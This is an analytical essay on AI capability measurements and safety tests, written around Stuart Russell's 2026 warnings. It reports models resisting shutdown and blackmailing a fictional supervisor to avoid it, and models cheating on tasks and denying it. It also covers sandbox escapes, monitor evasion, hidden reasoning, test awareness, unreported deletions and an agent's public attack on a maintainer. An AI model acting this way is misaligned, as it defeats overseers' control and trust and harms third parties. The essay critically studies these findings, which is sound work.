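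Developers go beyond imitation, however. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents tied to a purely predictive base model. The training rewards good results and penalises straying too far from what the base model would have done. Cohen and colleagues argue that this tie becomes unreliable once the agent is advanced enough. On their description, today's models are hybrids of imitation and reinforcement learning, and the fixed-goal argument should fit them better as developers rely more on rewards for completing long tasks. As Clark writes, it is an open empirical question whether such a model represents shutdown as a cost.

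The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a model blocks its switch to finish a task, the resistance should fade once the task is done or shutdown no longer threatens it. Resistance copied from human writing could appear with no task at stake, and might depend more on how the scenario is written. The shutdown resistance that laboratories have recorded could come from either source or both. In an interview published as *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), Russell warned against assuming that a system that behaves intelligently does so for human reasons, a caution that should also apply when a system behaves badly.

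The fixed-goal argument also depends on the machine being able to plan, since a robot that cannot foresee its shutdown has no reason to prevent it. Russell told Bello in 2024 that planning was noticeably absent from the latest models, but that company executives were describing laboratory systems that could make and carry out plans with hundreds of steps. He said that combining that ability with direct access to the internet, bank accounts and email would create the situation of maximal risk.

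## Measurements of growing capability

Growing capability was the first of the three signals Russell named in Paris, and it is the easiest to check. Earlier that month, policymakers had received the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of dramatic forecasts about AI, were both among the senior advisers who commented on the draft. Narayanan's involvement makes the report a better check on Russell than Russell's own involvement might suggest.

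Bengio and colleagues found that AI had kept improving, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision. Leading systems had answered International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal level. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. But leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture and to recover from basic errors during long tasks. Difficulty recovering from errors would make it hard for an agent to complete an escape that takes many steps.

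The review classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German technology outlet's summary, reports that AI systems have become better at operating autonomously and that the risk of losing control remains. Russell had gone further in New Delhi a few days before Paris, saying that people already seemed to be losing control. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review makes no policy recommendations.

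The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. The report's press release, which the news agency AAP carried, adds that some models change their behaviour when they detect a test. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* also notes that tests before release do not always predict what a system does afterwards. Measurements of capability may therefore be too low.

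### How METR measures a time horizon

The half-hour figure probably comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox, who helped write the review, calls METR's chart of "time horizons" a key reference for it. A time horizon expresses the difficulty of the work an AI system can do as the time that work takes a person.

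Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, a person takes three seconds to identify which of four files is a shell script, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

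METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, timed them on most of the tasks, and estimated times for the rest. The length of a timed task is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

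Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to that decline:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. The fit gives two numbers for each agent, h and β. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

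With natural logarithms, the formula gives odds of success equal to (h/t)^β. For an agent with a five-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, the odds fall by a factor of four each time the task becomes five times longer.

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 25 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

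This agent's 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is five hours, which is about the ratio Kwa and colleagues found, so it could correctly be called either a one-hour or a five-hour agent. Policymakers who read in the review that agents could "reliably" do half an hour's work, and then saw horizons of several hours on METR's chart, were probably looking at figures for different success rates.

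The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent spends on them. An agent usually finishes the work several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its chance of success averages 50% at the horizon but varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

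The person in the comparison is also new to the work. When METR tried the method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between about 17 minutes and an hour.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 29 January 2026, less than four weeks before Russell spoke, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), or a little over four months. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

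| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR added the last of these models on 20 February, four days before the speech, with a first estimate of 14 and a half hours. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), published the day after Russell spoke, said the reaction had gone "from feverish to panicked". In early March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the corrected estimate as about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best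 model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later thought this prediction was much too conservative.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is huge because of flaws in the test. To locate the point where an agent starts to fail, METR needs many tasks that the agent can't do, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Since May 2026 METR has marked every figure above 16 hours as unreliable.

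Russell complained in 2024 that the latest models could not plan. Long tasks usually need some planning, so the rising horizon is indirect evidence that models have improved at it. Kwa and colleagues also examined failed attempts. In 12 of its 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work. The later OpenAI model o1 did so in only 2 of its 32 failures, though it gave up too early in half of them.

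METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, close to METR's January estimate. Models did much worse at work that requires judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

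### Paid work

The tasks in the Remote Labor Index are jobs that someone once paid a freelancer to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to a July 2026 report by ifeng, a Chinese news site, it has 240 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

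An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human reviewers compare the result with a professional's work on the same brief and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or 6 out of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, or 10 projects, so the best score Russell could have quoted in Paris was very low. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its successor, Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for the next best models in its table.

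Some of that gain came from better use of the models. In the July round, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. The distinction matters for judging how much the models themselves improved, but it matters less for safety because other people can build the same arrangement.

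The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing human reviewers with AI ones, which rated GPT-5.5's work nearly three times too highly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself.

### Do the measurements exaggerate?

Many people read more into METR's chart than it supports. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often people share it as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

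The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. Developers can train on such tasks in bulk, so progress on them may be faster than on other tasks. Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this and rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. This answers the concern reasonably well for the rate of progress but less well for the level of capability, and METR later found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

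Naam (2026) also disputes the level, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. One extrapolation of METR's trend put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He is criticizing other people's extrapolation of METR's trend, though, and he considers the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no system could reach the 80% threshold.

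The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covered regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research, and the leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Together with the 41.3% result on freelance projects, these tests suggest that AI's ability to do real work is well behind its benchmark scores but rising fast.

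A third objection, to the word "exponential", comes from Lewis (2026), who argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether one improvement was larger than another. A doubling from four minutes to eight may not be the same step as a doubling from four hours to eight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI well overall, with a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. But ifeng reports that on the Remote Labor Index, the link between longer human time and greater difficulty for AI breaks down.

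In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could still shift an individual model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Policymakers can therefore trust the direction and rough speed of the trend on software tasks much more than the time horizon estimated for any one model.

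### What a system can do and what it will do

Capability measurements are most reassuring when the results are poor. If a system cannot complete an hour-long hacking task, its owners have little reason to worry about whether it would attempt a week-long one. Kwa and colleagues list self-replication outside human control among the things that sufficiently capable systems could do, and many developers use capability results to decide which safeguards a model needs. As systems become able to complete longer tasks, fewer harmful acts are beyond their ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed that they could carry out a serious computer break-in.

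The unreliability that Naam and Epoch describe is a good reason not to rely on an AI system for work, but it is less reassuring about harm that has to happen only once. A system can become dangerous well before it becomes reliable. An agent with a 20% chance of success at each attempt would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. The real chance may be lower, because attempts are not independent, as GPT-5's consistent failures on a third of the tasks near its horizon show, and because people may notice the first failure and prevent further attempts.

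None of these numbers measures a system's propensity to commit harmful acts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of Russell's speech, treats whether systems would take catastrophic actions in practice as a separate line of work that METR was only beginning to explore. METR considers this work difficult because AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better when they are.

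## Laboratory tests of dangerous behaviour

Researchers usually measure a model's propensity for dangerous behaviour with safety tests, and Russell's argument in Paris relied on them. Leading models had failed several by the time he spoke. Two of the best-known experiments date from 2025. Models blackmailed a fictional supervisor in one and kept working after a shutdown notice in the other.

### Blackmail in an invented company

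*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested models as email agents at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts that Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

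The study covered 16 models from several developers. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Some other models attempted it far less often. Lynch and colleagues found that a threat of replacement could produce blackmail even when the replacement would pursue the same goal. When they removed both the threat and any conflict over goals, the models did not resort to blackmail.

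That control condition links the behaviour to the pressure rather than to a general habit of threatening people. A hundred runs are also enough to estimate a rate of 96% to within a few percentage points, so luck does not explain the result. But every run used much the same plot, in which the model had no obvious way to avoid shutdown except by using a compromising secret it had been given. Lynch and colleagues deliberately designed it this way, and they reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

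DeepSeek-R1 had the same reason to misbehave as the other models and did so in about four runs in five. That rate is high, but it shows that the word "invariably" in Koch's account of Russell's Munich session is wrong.

### Working past a shutdown notice

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. In total, they ran more than 100,000 trials.

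According to Thorstad, the three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instructions about how to treat it. Palisade then added instructions to the user's message.

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
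| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

The top row has the highest numbers but is probably the least worrying. The models had been told only to finish the problems, not that the shutdown took priority, so continuing to work was not necessarily defiance. The second row is harder to excuse, because Grok 4 was explicitly told to allow the shutdown and ignored that instruction in nearly three-quarters of runs.

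Schlatter and colleagues also found that models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes) than when it was in the user's message. In the worst case, resistance reached 97%. The difference matters because most developers would put a safety rule in the system prompt.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment in 2025 with clearer instructions. They told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to keep requesting problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening because the developers were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

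That last result is relevant to two explanations for shutdown resistance, that the model is trying to finish its task and that it has copied a reluctance to die from human writing. A model with a copied fear of death should resist harder when told it will be deleted, but these models stopped resisting. This fits the idea that they resisted because it was unclear which of two instructions took priority, and stopped once someone explained. The test covered only three models in one set-up, however, so some models may still resist because of a copied fear of death.

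Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer a catastrophe from Palisade's results. The task involved no serious harm, there was only one study of one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions solved the problem. The first two are plainly right. The third is weaker, because without any instruction the three most capable of the thirteen models all resisted. The fourth depends on operators knowing in advance which instruction will work on their model. In Palisade's tests, "comply" was enough for GPT-5 but made only a modest difference to Grok 4, and an operator would have learned that by trying to switch each one off.

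Thorstad is arguing against a stronger claim than most policymakers need to consider, which is that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The experiment gives very little support to that claim. It does show that in 2025 three of the best models on the market would continue past a shutdown notice unless they were told not to, and sometimes even when they were told.

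### The apes and the objection to staged tests

The most thorough criticism of this research came from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models before release. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

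The ape research began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Her keepers raised her like a child and wrote down her most impressive moments, without working out how often she might have produced them by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

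Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in work on scheming: an exciting hypothesis, too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, and no clear account of what would count as evidence against it. They asked researchers to fix these and to stop describing models in human terms without good reason. They thought much of the research was not rigorous enough to support strong claims that the models were dangerous or that they were safe, and they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously.

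Some of the set-ups they describe do look like prompting. In one study, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models then came across information that their developers wanted something different, and some disabled an oversight mechanism when they had the chance. A model that does this may be obeying the order too literally. That is still a fault, but a different one from having secret plans. In another study, agents playing chess against a powerful program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, and did so more when researchers had told them they could not win by normal play.

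The two experiments from 2025 meet only part of this criticism. Both reported rates over many runs rather than anecdotes, and both changed one condition at a time, but neither tested the mundane explanation for its results. For Palisade, that explanation is an ambiguous instruction, and DeepMind's follow-up suggests that it accounts for a good part of the result. For the blackmail study, it is that a language model trained on a great deal of fiction recognised the scenario as a story. The inbox contained little besides an affair and a deadline, and a person reading those emails in a novel would also expect blackmail.

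Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to *Lessons from a Chimp*, but the case for staged tests doesn't depend on the scenarios being lifelike. Engineers crash cars into concrete walls at speeds few drivers will ever experience, because with enough cars on the road, somebody will. Likewise, if a situation like the one in the blackmail study came up once in a million tasks and agents performed a billion tasks a year, it would come up a thousand times a year. The comparison is limited because an agent, unlike a car, may be able to tell a test from a real situation.

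Summerfield and colleagues accept that there are good theoretical reasons to look for such behaviour, including badly specified rewards and the many examples of scheming in human writing. They add that agents already choose intermediate steps that nobody asked for, such as downloading software to finish a coding job. These arguments make the hypothesis worth testing but don't show how often the behaviour occurs.

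The dispute over describing models in human terms is partly about taste, but "the model wants to survive" and "the model is trying to finish its task" lead to different predictions, and the second set was more accurate in DeepMind's experiment. The recipient of a blackmail email is affected the same way whether or not the sender had a motive, and a government deciding whether to allow such agents into offices could reasonably ignore the question of motive.

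### Cheating at ordinary tasks

Since the speech, much of the testing has moved from dramatic plots such as blackmail to reward hacking, in which a system cheats to satisfy an automatic check without doing the job. Reward hacking is much easier to study because it turns up in ordinary work and testers can agree on what counts as cheating.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave five frontier models a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A week later, Kouremetis (2026) published a larger study, *Every Model Cheats*, for the security company Dreadnode. It tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, and a reviewer checked each of the 1,518 runs separately. Models cheated by looking up published solutions online or reading the answers in the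 testing system's files.

Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. For example, the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs it examined from a similar benchmark. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and, in the strictest version, listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest wording.

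Four models apparently cheated more after the warnings, but this finding is somewhat uncertain. The totals imply a single run for each combination of model, task and instruction, so each wording was tested in only 23 runs per model. The overall drop in cheating is solid because it rests on hundreds of runs. As in Palisade's result, clear instructions removed most of the bad behaviour but did not work for every model.

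*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is a better example of the rigour that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, and registered the plans in advance, which stops a researcher from choosing the most striking result afterwards. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

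In the first round, when the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat in front of them, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with a clean record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

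Because Vaid changed only what the agents had seen, the differences can't be due to the tasks or the models. The study doesn't depend on a theory of what the agents want. It provides evidence about cheating but little about escape or blackmail, and the link between them is indirect. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

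In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements of how often AI models cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average cheating rate for each of 20 models over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

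| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary enormously among products on sale at the same time, and two of the most capable models are near the top of the table. So cheating does not simply increase with capability, and developers can evidently do a lot to reduce it. Anyone repeating Russell's "all those tests" in December 2026 would have to explain the first two rows. But a rate of 0.8% adds up faster for an agent in constant use than for a person. At a thousand similar tasks a day, the best model in the table would cheat about eight times a day.

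### Sandboxes and monitors

The test closest to the danger in the caption from Paris, agents "escaping or plotting to escape", uses a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain an agent. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

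Anthropic's models therefore improved on this measure by a factor of about twelve within a year, although the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to show which did better. But in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2. In the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating but disputed another of Anthropic's risk judgements.

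Sandboxes are one layer of protection, and monitors are another. A monitor is usually a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works, so that someone can stop the agent before it causes harm. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening. In the institute's tests, newer models more often solved hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked to, were better at controlling what their reasoning showed. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

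These are mostly findings about capability. The testers told the models to escape, so the results don't measure how often a model would try without being told to. They matter because they remove a reason to be calm about the propensity results. A 3.1% rate of sandbox-breaking is tolerable if a monitor catches nearly all of it, but much less so if the monitor misses a good share. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the institute's report, that some of the decline came faster than they had expected.

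A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached its answer. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time. Similarly, when testers read a model's reasoning to find out why it sent a blackmail email, the reasoning may omit the real cause.

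### When a model recognises a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. It undermines safety tests just as a known inspection date undermines a restaurant inspection, and it has been rising.

Anthropic had evidence in 2025 that a model's belief about whether it is being tested can affect its behaviour. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else in those runs might have affected both the conclusion and the behaviour. Still, the result counts against the idea that models blackmail only because they recognise the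 scenario as a test.

Later models have become more suspicious that they are being tested. In an AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), though considering this is much weaker than believing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more demanding measure from Anthropic's own audit, in which an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

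cheema complains that Anthropic did not report which way the awareness pushed the model, or how far. This is a serious gap. If the model was more careful in those transcripts, then the audit makes it look safer than it is. If it was more reckless, because it took the consequences to be imaginary, the audit makes it look worse. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and a 43% score suggests that it often doesn't.

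The fall in sandbox-breaking from 39% to 3.1% is similarly hard to interpret. It could reflect better training, or the model may have learned to spot a suspiciously weak sandbox. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Test awareness also gives developers an excuse for a bad result, since they can argue that the model was playing along with an obvious fiction. Even if they are right, a model that behaves badly whenever it believes that nothing is real is safe only as long as that belief is correct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it got into other organisations' systems.

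Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or implausible replies from software tools can reveal that a scenario is a test. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them, where there are fewer such signs to recognise. But realistic tests take a lot of work to build, and as models become more capable, they probably get better at noticing details the testers overlooked.

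### How much a failed test should count

Whether a failure is alarming depends on how often a harmless model would fail the same test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much. Write D for "the model is dangerous", H for "the model is harmless" and F for "it fails the test". Then

P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(F given D) × P(D) + P(F given H) × P(H)]

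Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones fail a certain test. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones would fail. Half of the models that fail would therefore be dangerous, so a failed test raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 50%.

Now suppose that the scenario is so contrived that harmless models fail it 60% of the time. They produce 540 failures and the dangerous models still produce 90, so only about 14% of the 630 failures come from dangerous models. The developer can publish the headline "model fails safety test" in both cases, but a reader's estimate of the danger should rise fivefold in the first case and barely change in the second.

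Test awareness lowers the rate at which dangerous models fail tests. If dangerous models recognised half of all tests and always passed those, they would fail 45% of the time instead of 90%, while harmless models would behave as before.

| Harmless models fail | Dangerous models fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 90% | 14% | 2.7% |
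| 10% | 45% | 33% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 45% | 7.7% | 13% |

With the better test, recognition makes both a pass and a fail less informative. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to only 6.4%, compared with 1.2% without recognition. In the bottom row, the test is misleading because harmless models fail more often than dangerous ones, so a fail slightly lowers the chance of danger and a pass slightly raises it.

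The example also shows why Palisade's rewording was useful. Critics can cite the follow-up to dismiss the original result, but clearer instructions also make the test more informative because they remove the innocent reason for failing. Testers could learn little from resistance when nobody had mentioned how to treat a shutdown. Once they had asked for compliance and GPT-5 and o3 almost always complied, Grok 4's 72% failure rate became much harder to explain away.

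Repeating a weak test is of limited help. In the 60% case, it would take six independent failures to raise the probability of danger above one half. A hundred runs of one scenario are not independent tests, because they all share any flaws in the scenario. Tests by six laboratories, each using a different design, would provide more evidence than another 100,000 trials of the maths problems.

Nobody knows the true values for any real test. Estimating how often harmless models fail would require a set of models that everyone agrees are harmless, and no such set exists. Control conditions are the nearest substitute, which is why the absence of blackmail in the version without threats is as informative as the 96% result. Choosing a starting probability also requires judgement, and someone who starts at 1% will reach a far lower estimate than someone who starts at 10%.

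The gap between 14% and 50% may matter less to a government than to a scientist. Either figure is far too low to establish that a model is dangerous, but under Russell's burden of proof the developer would not get permission to release it in either case.

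## Incidents outside the laboratory

A few days before the Paris speech, Russell told an audience in New Delhi about an AI agent that had misbehaved outside a test. It had publicly attacked a software developer who had rejected its code, and NDTV quotes Russell as saying that this was "not something that any human being told him to do". If he was right, the main objection to staged tests does not apply to this case, because nobody had set up the situation to produce the result.

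### An agent turns on a maintainer

The developer was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun offered the project a small change to make the library run faster. In a blog entry of 12 February, Willison (2026) said he thought the code was clearly AI-generated and the account ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents that had appeared about two weeks earlier.

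In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh says he rejected the change because Matplotlib's maintainers want a person involved in every new contribution, and because he had written up the task for beginners to learn from. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice against non-human contributors. It had searched his past work and personal details for signs of ego and fear of competition. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The agent later apologised. NDTV reports that the account also took the post down, but Shambaugh writes that the post stayed up after the apology.

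The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, on about 17 February, in a statement that Shambaugh published. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software by itself. The operator had told the agent to blog about its work and manage its own reminders, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

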